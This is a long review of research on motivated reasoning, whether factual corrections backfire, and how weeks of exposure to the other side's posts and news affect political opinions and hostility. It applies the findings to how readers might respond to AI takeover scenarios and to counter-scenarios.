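People judged the version that suited their politics more favourably, with an average effect of r = 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. This is roughly half a standard deviation, much larger than the typical persuasive effect in Coppock's experiments. The bias did not differ reliably between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

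The analysis cannot show whether the bias stops people from changing their minds. Ditto and colleagues excluded studies that measured only general attitudes, such as support for the death penalty after reading about it, because people with different prior beliefs can rationally reach different conclusions from the same information.

The same objection applies to ratings of quality. The supporter and opponent in the example above rated the same study differently because they started with different beliefs about deterrence, even though neither wanted it to be wrong. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely", and they tried to make them less plausible by using closely matched information. But people who read closely matched texts can still start with different beliefs, so a gap in ratings is weak evidence of motivation on its own.

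Motivated reasoning could also be real without causing backlash. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little argued from his theoretical models that motivated reasoning would often weaken the effect of information instead. He suggested that it might even explain why people's beliefs don't converge when they see the same information. Coppock's experiments are strong evidence that arguments don't usually backfire, but they don't rule out motivated reasoning of this kind.

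### Ideology and moral conviction

Some psychologists think that conservatives are especially slow to change their minds, others that people at both political extremes are, and others that no side stands out. Researchers from these camps designed a joint test for *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). They considered 44 measures of rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people update a belief after seeing evidence. They registered their plans in advance, and a colleague who had championed none of the three views analysed the data.

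Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements, such as the claim that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw evidence for each statement and rated it again. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% raised their rating and 11% to 25% lowered it.

In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals raised theirs by 14.7 points and conservatives by 12.8. Political extremity also made little difference. A person one standard deviation more extreme than average typically updated by at most 1.5 points less, even though Bowes and colleagues had recruited extra people from the extremes for the second study.

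These results are good evidence that ideology is a poor guide to who will update, but weaker evidence about how much people changed their minds. Every participant saw supporting evidence, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and some may have raised their ratings because that seemed to be expected. In the first study, the evidence was little more than a sentence attributing the statement to university research. The people who lowered their ratings may not have been reacting against the evidence, because some people give a different number when they answer a question twice, and there was no unexposed group to show how often that happens.

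Moral conviction may matter more for ratings. In a two-wave experiment with US adults, *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) found that biased assimilation was strongest for attitudes people held as moral convictions. The more people moralized an issue, the more favourably they judged scientific findings and expert recommendations that supported their side. They seem to have become less critical of supporting evidence, whereas Edwards and Smith found that people worked harder to refute opposing arguments. The bias hardly affected their general attitudes to science. This result concerns how people judge evidence, so it doesn't show that moral conviction stops them from changing their minds.

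### Long stories, group loyalties and the future

These experiments used texts ranging from a sentence to a newspaper article, but a takeover scenario can take an evening to read. A longer text contains more evidence, but it also gives readers more to dispute and more chances to stop reading. Guess and Coppock note that their findings may apply less well outside experiments, where people may avoid information they disagree with.

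The evidence also has a gap around strong group loyalties. The experiments compared Democrats with Republicans, but Coppock excludes group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions, from his claim. These cues can push people in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for example, usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. John Sides, who also took part in the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, questioned how often political arguments reach people without such cues. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might push people's views further apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other. A reader who sees *AI 2027* mainly as the work of a rival camp might therefore respond differently from someone reading about the minimum wage in a survey.

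None of these experiments asked people for the probability of an event that nobody can yet check. Someone reading a study of the death penalty can ask whether the researchers chose comparable states. No data can yet settle whether AI will take control by 2035, so readers have to judge which steps in a scenario are plausible. If sceptics and worried readers disagree more about plausibility than supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagree about sound research, the same scenario could have quite different likelihood ratios for them, and they would no longer update in parallel.

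## Do corrections backfire?

Telling people that a claim is false rarely makes them believe it more strongly. The idea that corrections often backfire became popular after a 2010 article reported this effect in two small experiments. Larger studies of dozens of other claims have found almost no sign of it. More commonly, corrections remove only part of a false belief, and their effect then fades.

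### The Iraqi weapons experiment

For *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in autumn 2005. In the story, President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read a correction. It reported that Charles Duelfer, an adviser to the CIA director, had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons and no programme to make them when US troops invaded in March 2003.

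The students then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that Iraq had large stockpiles and an active programme just before the invasion, but that Saddam was able to hide or destroy the weapons right before the troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%.

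The difference among conservatives would have almost disappeared if about four of those who read the correction had answered differently. The statement was also an awkward test because it included an explanation of why nobody had found any weapons. A student who learned from the correction that no weapons had been found could have thought this was consistent with Saddam having hidden them.

Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiment again in spring 2006 with a simpler statement that did not mention hiding or destroying anything. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that the weapons had existed. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the new wording may have left less room for counter-arguments. Conservatives may also have come to care less about the war, or to justify it on other grounds, as the Bush administration was doing.

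The 197 students who took part in 2006 also read other stories. In one, Bush claimed that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue. Some students also read a correction stating that revenue had fallen for three years after the first big cut in 2001 and had not fully recovered. Among 60 conservatives, 67% of those who read the correction agreed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not read it. Among the other students, the figures were similar, at 28% and 31%.

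Another story tested a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had restricted only its federal funding. The correction worked on centrists and conservatives. It had no clear effect on liberals, the group most inclined to believe the claim, but it did not backfire.

### Two ways a correction could backfire

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of backfire. A worldview backfire occurs when a correction threatens something important to a person's politics or identity. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that the person thinks up counter-arguments and may then have more reasons for the original belief in mind than before.

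A familiarity backfire does not require such a motive, because people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who reads a leaflet stating that a vaccine will not alter your DNA may later remember the link between the vaccine and altered DNA but forget the "not". If this happens, it should mostly affect people who had never heard the claim, whereas a worldview backfire should mostly affect those who already believe it.

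The evidence for familiarity backfires was weak from the start. When Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) wrote *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, they knew of only one clear demonstration, in an unpublished manuscript. In that study, people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they remembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer. A later experiment with vaccine myths also reported a backfire. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker and colleagues (2023) repeated that experiment with several questions about each belief instead of one, and did not reproduce the effect.

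### Attempts to find the effect again

Nyhan and Reifler had also tried to correct the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu. In *The limitations of the backfire effect*, Haglin (2017) repeated that experiment as part of a larger study of flu vaccines and found no backfire.

The largest search for a backfire effect was Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics where backfire seemed most likely. They compared people who read a false claim and its correction with people who read only the false claim. None of the 52 corrections backfired. According to their results as quoted in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections clearly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

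In these figures, corrections on some issues had no clear effect among liberals or conservatives. This is much less alarming than a backfire, because the corrections did no harm. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, likewise found no worldview backfire when they corrected claims made by Donald Trump. In both of their experiments, people believed the false claims less after the explanation than before.

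Prike and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested corrections of claims that readers had never seen, where a familiarity backfire seems most likely. They wrote fictional news reports, such as one about a footballer who would miss an important match. Some readers read that his absence was not due to a failed drug test, though nobody had told them it was. They then answered open questions, such as how the situation could be avoided in future, which gave them a chance to mention drugs.

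In three experiments with 1,156 people, such corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week, except among sceptical readers in the third experiment. For that experiment, Prike and colleagues chose stories meant to make readers doubt the correction. Sceptical readers mentioned the denied cause more often than people who had read no correction. One of them, told that a sports arena had not caused a government's deficit, wrote "so it is probably due to the sports arena". The effect did not appear when readers answered on rating scales instead.

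That reader's reasoning makes some sense. Officials seldom deny something that nobody has alleged, so a denial can suggest that someone had grounds for the allegation. Readers who distrust the officials give the denial little weight, but they can still infer that the allegation had some basis. Nyhan and Reifler had doubted that distrust of the media could explain their result, because people who distrust a correction should ignore it. The sports arena answer shows how distrust could instead make a correction backfire.

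### How unsteady answers look like backfire

A correction will seem to backfire on some people even when it works on everyone. Suppose 90 people all believe a false claim to the same degree, 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Whenever they rate their belief, each person is equally likely to mark two points too low, the right number, or two points too high, so the answers are 3, 5 or 7.

They then read a correction that lowers everyone's real belief to 3. Their second answers will be 1, 3 or 5. The table shows the expected number of people giving each combination of first and second answers, and what would happen without the correction.

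| Change from first answer to second | People, no correction | People, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Down 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Down 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Down 2 | 20 | 30 |
| None | 30 | 20 |
| Up 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Up 4 | 10 | 0 |

After the correction, ten people appear to believe the claim more strongly than before. They happened to answer 3 the first time and 5 the second, but their real belief fell as much as everyone else's. Without a correction, 30 people would have given a higher answer the second time. If answers had been off by only one point instead of two, nobody's belief would have appeared to rise after the correction. Averaging each person's answers to two equally unreliable questions with unrelated errors would reduce the number who appear to rise from ten to between five and six, only about one of them by as much as two points.

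*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested whether real data look like this. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims included political ones, such as that women earn less mainly because employers pay them less for the same job, and nonpolitical ones, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. One group then read a correction of each claim, and a control group did not. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

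On average, the corrections clearly reduced belief, and no single claim showed a reliable backfire. The closest case was the meat claim about Marmite. In the second experiment, people who had read that Marmite is made from yeast believed the meat claim slightly more three weeks later than the control group had at the start, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of claims tested.

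Swire-Thompson and colleagues also counted how many people raised their rating of a claim by two points or more. In the first experiment, an average of 13% did so after a correction, compared with 24% in the control group. In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25%. (The article prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its wording shows.) So people often came to believe a false claim more, but about half as often after a correction. Without a control group, an experimenter could have mistaken that 13% for people whose belief the correction had strengthened.

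The share of people who moved up ranged from about 3% to 34% across claims in the second experiment. It was highest for claims with low test-retest reliability, meaning that the control group's first answers did not predict their second answers well. The correlation between reliability and the share moving up was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. How important people considered a claim made no clear difference. Strongly believed claims were no more likely to backfire than others, contrary to what the worldview explanation predicts.

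This correlation follows partly from the method, since more people's answers will rise when answers fluctuate more. The comparison with the control group is therefore stronger evidence against backfire than the correlation. Reliability may be low because a question measures a settled belief poorly, or because people have no settled belief to measure, as when Americans are asked about Marmite. More people's answers rose on unfamiliar claims, but those claims were also the least reliable, so 21 claims were too few to separate the two explanations.

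Unsteady answers affect the 2005 experiment differently, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared groups formed at random. Errors would push answers up and down equally in both groups and balance out in large groups, but they may not have balanced out among only 33 conservatives. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and two colleagues also suggests that unreliable measurement contributes to reported backfires. They examined 31 studies with 72 measures, half of which relied on a single question. Single questions produced 81% of the reported backfires, including all of the familiarity backfires.

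### Nyhan's later view, and what defenders can still say

Nyhan has since changed his mind about how common the effect is. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) points out that only two of his and Reifler's five original studies found a backfire effect, and concludes that such effects are "extremely rare in practice". In an earlier study that he and Reifler ran with Wood and Porter, correcting a statement by Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

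False beliefs can last even if corrections work. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that such beliefs last because corrections seldom reach the right people, their effects wear off, and politicians keep repeating the false claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

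Some researchers still defend the effect. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists several reported cases, including one in which Republicans became less supportive of measures against climate change after reading about its possible effects on health. The article also models how such reactions could arise, assuming that people dislike both seeming extreme compared with those around them and misrepresenting their own views. Under these assumptions, learning what others think can sometimes push a person's expressed attitude in the opposite direction.

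Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a backfire. A Republican could accept that climate change harms health and still turn against a climate policy because the message seems intended to promote it. Wood and Porter would not call that a backfire, because only an attitude has changed. Nor would they count a similar reaction in Christopher Bail's Twitter experiment, which exposed people to the other side's posts for weeks but did not correct a specific false claim.

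Defenders of the backfire effect can also correctly point out that the large studies may have missed the people for whom corrections are most likely to backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists or test whether a correction is riskier when it feels like a personal threat. But they note that reports of worldview backfire have always concerned subgroups, and that the subgroups differ from study to study. We would expect this pattern if the results were due to chance, though it doesn't rule out a real effect in some small group.

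### How much of a false belief does a correction remove?

Researchers now disagree about how well corrections work. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 74 research reports and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues objected that this result came from pooling two different effects. Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

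Suppose people who have never heard a false claim would rate it 3 out of 10, people who hear it rate it 7, and people who hear it and then read a correction rate it 5. The correction effect is the drop from 7 to 5, and the misinformation persistence effect is the remaining gap between 5 and 3. Each is two points. Chan and Albarracin counted the first as positive and the second as negative when they averaged across studies. In this example the two cancel out, giving a "debunking effect" of zero, even though the correction reversed half of the false claim's effect on ratings.

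Chan and Albarracin argue that debunking a claim means removing it, and that only 28% of the experiments reported both effects. They also found signs that studies with ineffective corrections had gone unpublished, and pooling made the data look less lopsided. They do not deny that corrections help, and the correction effect on its own was 0.39 standard deviations. That is substantial but much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in their earlier analysis of corrections in general, and the missing studies mean even 0.39 may be too high.

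The separate correction effect is the better guide to whether corrections backfire. Chan and Albarracin's statement that a negative debunking effect would signal backfiring is misleading. If the correction in the example had lowered belief only from 7 to 6, their pooled figure would be negative, even though people believed the claim less than before. Both sides of the dispute agree that corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

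### Why a counter-scenario is not a correction

All these experiments rely on claims that researchers can treat as false. Nyhan and Reifler define a misperception as a belief about a factual matter that clear evidence and expert opinion do not support. By that standard, someone who thinks Marmite is made of meat is mistaken, and an experimenter can tell whether a change in that belief is an improvement. Nobody can do this for the claim that AI will take control by 2035, because the evidence is unclear and experts disagree.

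A reader who moves away from a counter-scenario may therefore be responding sensibly. Suppose a worried reader, who thinks the probability of takeover is 40%, reads the "Optimistic" timeline, in which a trade war and the destruction of TSMC's factory hold AI back. She finds it less reassuring than she expected. She decides that if avoiding takeover depends on events like these, it is less likely than she had thought, and she raises her estimate to 45%. This counts as a backfire because the counter-scenario strengthened the belief it was meant to counter, even though she may have reasoned well.

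The research on corrections applies more directly to factual mistakes about the scenarios. For example, someone may mistake the year in the title of *AI 2027* for its authors' median date. Correcting them will probably make their belief more accurate, though some of the effect may wear off within a few weeks.

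## What happens when people see the other side's posts and news for weeks?

Seeing the other side's posts and news for weeks usually changes people's political opinions very little. In the two clearest exceptions, Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter account for a month became slightly more conservative, while Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month became more moderate. Feelings about the other party also shift a little. They seem to improve when people read the other side's own news and to worsen when people read attacks on that side.

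The evidence comes from field experiments in which people used their own accounts and screens in daily life. This setting is closer than a survey experiment to how someone might come across a takeover scenario and the replies to it over several weeks. All the experiments took place in the United States and dealt with party politics.

### Republicans who became more conservative

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that began in October 2017 with a survey of 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random subset of them $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side, though the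 offer did not mention this. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

Everyone answered ten policy questions before and after the month, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats who received it ended 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bots thus widened the gap between the parties by about 0.14 points.

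These figures cover everyone who received the offer, though only 57% of the Republicans and 65% of the Democrats accepted it. Bail and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who complied to different degrees.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Followed the bot all month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Answered some of the weekly questions correctly | +0.31 | −0.05 |
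| Answered all of them correctly | +0.60 | −0.14 |

The figures grow largely because a stricter definition of compliance produces a larger estimate from the same data, so they don't by themselves show that people who read more tweets moved further. Researchers usually take the difference between everyone who received an offer and everyone who did not, and divide it by the share who complied, assuming that the offer had no effect on anyone else. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 53 answered every question correctly. Dividing the overall difference of 0.12 by 53/316 gives about 0.7, not far from the published 0.60.

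The assumption is also doubtful here, because someone who followed the bot all month but got one question wrong had presumably read some of the tweets. That means 0.60 is probably too high. The safest estimate of the offer's effect is 0.12, which doesn't depend on the assumption.

The bots drew on 4,176 accounts, many belonging to prominent people and organizations, so a common objection is that they did not represent the views of ordinary opponents. Bail and colleagues note that such elites are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that Republicans may have been reacting against elites rather than liberal opinions. A neighbour who votes for the other party might have a different effect.

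Bail and colleagues also could not rule out that Republicans became more conservative because they saw more political messages of any kind. To test this, they would have needed a group that followed a bot from its own side. They suggest Republicans may also have been reacting to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted. The experiment is good evidence that this bot made Republicans more conservative, but weaker evidence that liberal arguments did so.

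### News that left opinions alone, and news that moved them

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, invited people to follow news outlets without paying them to do so. In February and March 2018, he recruited 37,494 American Facebook users. At the end of a survey, he invited some of them to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and others to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they were free to ignore those posts.

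Levy tracked the news browsing of 1,835 participants. Over the first two weeks, people invited to subscribe to opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites about 3 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the control group. Invited participants also shared more of the opposing outlets' posts, often without adding a comment. The invitation's effect on the slant of the news people read weakened over time, but Levy could still detect it after twelve weeks.

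But whether Levy had offered participants liberal or conservative outlets made almost no difference to their political opinions (0.005 standard deviations). He measured these about two months after the invitation, when 17,635 participants answered 20 questions about politicians and issues then in the news, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in elections. His data are hard to reconcile with an effect larger than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. He also found no sign of backlash among either liberals or conservatives, so the small average effect doesn't seem to come from persuasion in one group cancelling out backlash in the other.

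In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022), Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak chose sources because they seemed likely to provoke a backlash. They assigned 639 people to read the other side's most partisan sites for twelve days and 319 to a control group. Liberals read *Breitbart*, *The American Spectator* and *The Blaze*, while conservatives read *Mother Jones*, *Democracy Now* and *The Nation*. Every other day, participants chose a political article from one of these sites, pasted in its link and wrote a short reaction. About two thirds did so each time.

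At the end, 505 of the readers and 279 people in the control group answered 15 questions about the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump. The readers' opinions had not become more extreme than those of the control group, even among people with strong party loyalties. Those who read the most articles became more moderate on gun control.

The written reactions help explain why there was so little backlash. For every site except *The American Spectator*, more than half the participants wrote something neutral or positive, and fewer than one in ten used uncivil language. One Democrat picked an article by the commentator Ben Stein because they already liked him, and came away with "a new grain of respect for Trump". Participants could choose the articles least likely to annoy them, which is a weakness of the experiment.

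The clearest movement towards the other side comes from a study of television viewers. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) studied regular Fox News viewers who hardly ever watched CNN. These viewers said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% of them identified as Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, while 459 others kept their usual habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They seem to have watched attentively, since the median participant answered 14 of 15 quiz questions correctly, according to a passage of the study quoted in Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid*.

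Watching CNN changed these viewers' factual beliefs, their attitudes, and which issues they thought mattered. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attributed this to "partisan coverage filtering", in which networks choose what to report partly by whether it helps their side. If so, a Fox viewer who turned to CNN would hear about events Fox had left out, as well as a different opinion of the events it had covered. Broockman and Kalla did not tell participants to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction notes, so some may have watched both.

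Broockman and Kalla's experiment shows that committed partisans can move towards the other side when they get a lot of its news. No CNN viewers took part, so the experiment can't show what would happen if both sides exchanged news. If CNN viewers had watched Fox, they might have moved towards its side, bringing the two groups closer still, or they might not have moved at all.

### Feelings about the other party

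Levy's participants kept their opinions but became slightly less hostile to the other party. He combined five measures of affective polarization, including how warmly people felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 and how upset they would be if their child married a supporter of the other party. People offered the other side's outlets ended up 0.03 standard deviations less hostile than people offered their own side's. Among those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06.

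Subscribing had a small effect, though it took only a few clicks. It narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about one degree on a scale from 0 to 100. In national surveys, that gap grew by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which respondents are counted.

These figures compare opposing news with more news from people's own side, rather than with no new subscriptions. Levy preferred this comparison because 49% of the control group completed the final survey, but only 46% of those invited to subscribe did. The people who dropped out might have differed from those who stayed. When he compared each group with the control group anyway, most of the effect seemed to come from the opposing news.

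Levy suggests that learning some of the other party's arguments made people feel better about it without leading them to agree with it. For example, a voter might learn why the other party opposes a tariff and find the reason sensible but minor. She would still support the tariff, but think better of its opponents. Consistent with this, the effect was largest on a question about how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found no strong evidence that participants had learned new facts or had come to see the other party as less extreme.

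By the same reasoning, a sceptic who reads *AI 2027* could decide that people who worry about AI takeover are more reasonable than he had thought, and still put its probability at 5%.

Casas and colleagues found no change in hostility towards the other party. On a few issues, such as immigration, their participants became slightly more negative about people who disagreed with them, but these effects were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With fewer than 800 participants, the experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size Levy found.

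A much larger experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced what people saw from their own side. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, including researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down some users' feeds. Among the 23,377 participants, such posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party, extreme opinions and belief in false claims.

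That result is limited evidence about opposing views, because posts from the other side replaced only some of the posts that were moved down. Most of the other replacements came from sources that leaned neither way. The study could also have missed effects as small as Levy's, which were only a quarter to half of the 0.12 standard deviations that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

The tone of political posts may matter more than which side they come from. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, and a biased view of politicized facts. A browser extension changed how many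 of these posts people saw over seven days. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Among 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. They ended 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Among another 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day to the feeds of the treated group, who ended 2.5 degrees colder. The added posts came from the readers' own side, so people came to like their opponents less after reading posts by their allies rather than by their opponents.

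Both effects are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues could not detect either change in the survey at the end.

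### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | How much | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Tweets from the other side's politicians, commentators and organizations | 24 a day for a month | Republicans moved away; no clear change among Democrats |
| Levy | Facebook posts from the other side's news outlets | About 31 more posts in the first two weeks | No change in opinions; slightly less hostility |
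| Casas and colleagues | Articles on the other side's most partisan sites | Up to six articles in twelve days | No clear change in opinions or hostility |
| Broockman and Kalla | CNN, for Fox News viewers | 5.8 hours a week for a month | Beliefs changed and attitudes became more moderate |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer Facebook posts from people's own side | About a third fewer for three months | No detectable change in opinions or hostility |
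| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile political posts on X | Seven days | About two degrees colder or warmer towards the other party |

The amount of exposure partly explains why Broockman and Kalla's viewers changed more of their beliefs than Casas's readers did. Casas's readers spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each article, or 16 minutes in total if they read all six. Broockman and Kalla's viewers watched roughly 25 hours of CNN.

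But the amount of exposure can't explain why people moved in different directions. Bail's bots sent more than 700 tweets over the month, and the Republicans moved away from the bots' views. The source probably matters. Levy suggests that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing news outlets do. A politician's tweet obviously comes from one side and has little room for evidence, whereas an hour of CNN includes many reports of events. Viewers may also trust a news report more than a politician.

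The studies' results also differed because they asked different questions. Bail asked about general policy positions, which people may have held for years. Broockman and Kalla also asked about factual beliefs, and people can learn about last week's news without reconsidering their views on immigration. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Levy also asked about current events and found no effect. But his participants saw only a few dozen extra posts among more than 2,000 in their feeds over two weeks.

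Levy attributes the contrast with Bail to differences in who complied. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would ignore a free invitation to subscribe to it, but might follow a liberal bot for $11, so paying people may bring in those most likely to react badly. This is plausible, but payment alone is unlikely to explain the backlash in Bail's experiment. Broockman and Kalla also paid their participants, nearly all of them Republicans who rarely chose to watch CNN, and those people moved towards it.

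The source and the amount seem to be the best explanations, though none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed. Bail's result could also be partly due to chance, but his team predicted in advance that conservatives would be more likely to react against opposing views, so it would be wrong to dismiss it on those grounds. Still, it is one result from one month on Twitter, and the other experiments give little reason to expect the same from news articles.

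### How rarely people see the other side

The researchers had to use money, invitations or altered feeds because people seldom seek out opposing views. Psychologists call the tendency to choose material that agrees with one's views selective exposure. In a separate article, summarized by PoliSciData, Broockman and Kalla found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that relatively few of the viewers whose politics match their channel also watch the other side's channels.

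Nyhan and colleagues found that in summer 2020 the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from their own side, so sealed echo chambers were not typical. Most of this material was not political, and posts classified as news made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

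People see few opposing posts partly because they do not ask for them and partly because the feed filters them out. Levy separated these causes with a simple identity:

posts seen from an outlet = subscribed or not (1 or 0) × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

In his experiment, people offered outlets on the other side saw an average of 31 extra posts in two weeks, compared with 64 for people offered outlets on their own side. The largest reason for this gap was the outlets' share of the feed. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they had subscribed to them. People were also less likely to subscribe to opposing outlets (48%, compared with 59% for outlets on their own side), and there was weak evidence that they used Facebook less after being offered them.

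Facebook's algorithm could show users fewer opposing posts without any information about their politics. If someone tends to scroll past posts from Fox News, an algorithm that favours posts people are likely to click will show that person fewer of them. Changing the algorithm would do little for people who subscribe only to outlets on their own side.

Levy estimates that a Facebook feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other party by almost 4 degrees. The estimate assumes people would keep reading such a feed, but he notes that they might move to another platform.

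Avoiding the other side's news can also keep people's opinion of it low. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala argue that partisans judge the other party's news sources by negative and inaccurate stereotypes. They found that people are hostile to outlets they rarely encounter, and argue that seeing those outlets directly can improve people's opinion of them. This is consistent with Casas's experiment, in which readers visited some of the most partisan sites in the country but, on average, rated the sites' views as fairly moderate.

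### Meeting a counter-scenario as a hostile quotation

A worried reader may never open Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. She may instead see a post by someone she follows that quotes a line about filtered air and adds, "He thinks air filters will stop a superintelligence." She has then seen his counter-scenario mentioned but has read almost none of it.

Two of these experiments came fairly close to testing hostile quotation, though none tested it directly. Levy's subscribers mostly saw posts straight from the news outlets, without comments from friends, and became slightly less hostile to the other party. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw more hostile posts from their own side became colder towards the other party. So an ally's mockery will probably make the worried reader like sceptics less, whereas reading Buterin's reply itself might have made her like them slightly more. Both experiments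 were about political parties, and people may feel less strongly about camps in the debate over AI.

The post's effect on her estimate of the chance of AI takeover is harder to predict, because Piccardi measured feelings and emotions but not beliefs about the world. The post leaves out Buterin's other defences and his point about deterrence, so it gives her little reason to lower that estimate from 40%.

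She might even raise her credence if she thinks the line about air filters is the sceptics' best reply. That would usually be a mistake, because someone who wants to ridicule a text will quote its weakest line whether the rest is good or bad. She is therefore almost as likely to see a weak line in a hostile post if the full reply is strong as if it is weak, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her credence should barely change. The same goes for a sceptic who knows *AI 2027* only from jokes about its ending.

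A post attacking an article could still do some good if it links to the full text and the reader follows the link. Levy found that people often visited opposing outlets' websites once those outlets' posts appeared in their feeds. But his participants had chosen to subscribe to the outlets, and nobody had told them beforehand that the articles were foolish.

Researchers who study readers of AI scenarios would need to ask how people encountered a counter-scenario. If they asked only whether people had "seen" Buterin's reply, they would group someone who saw it only through a mocking post with people who had read all of it. They might then blame the reply for hostility that the mocking post had caused.

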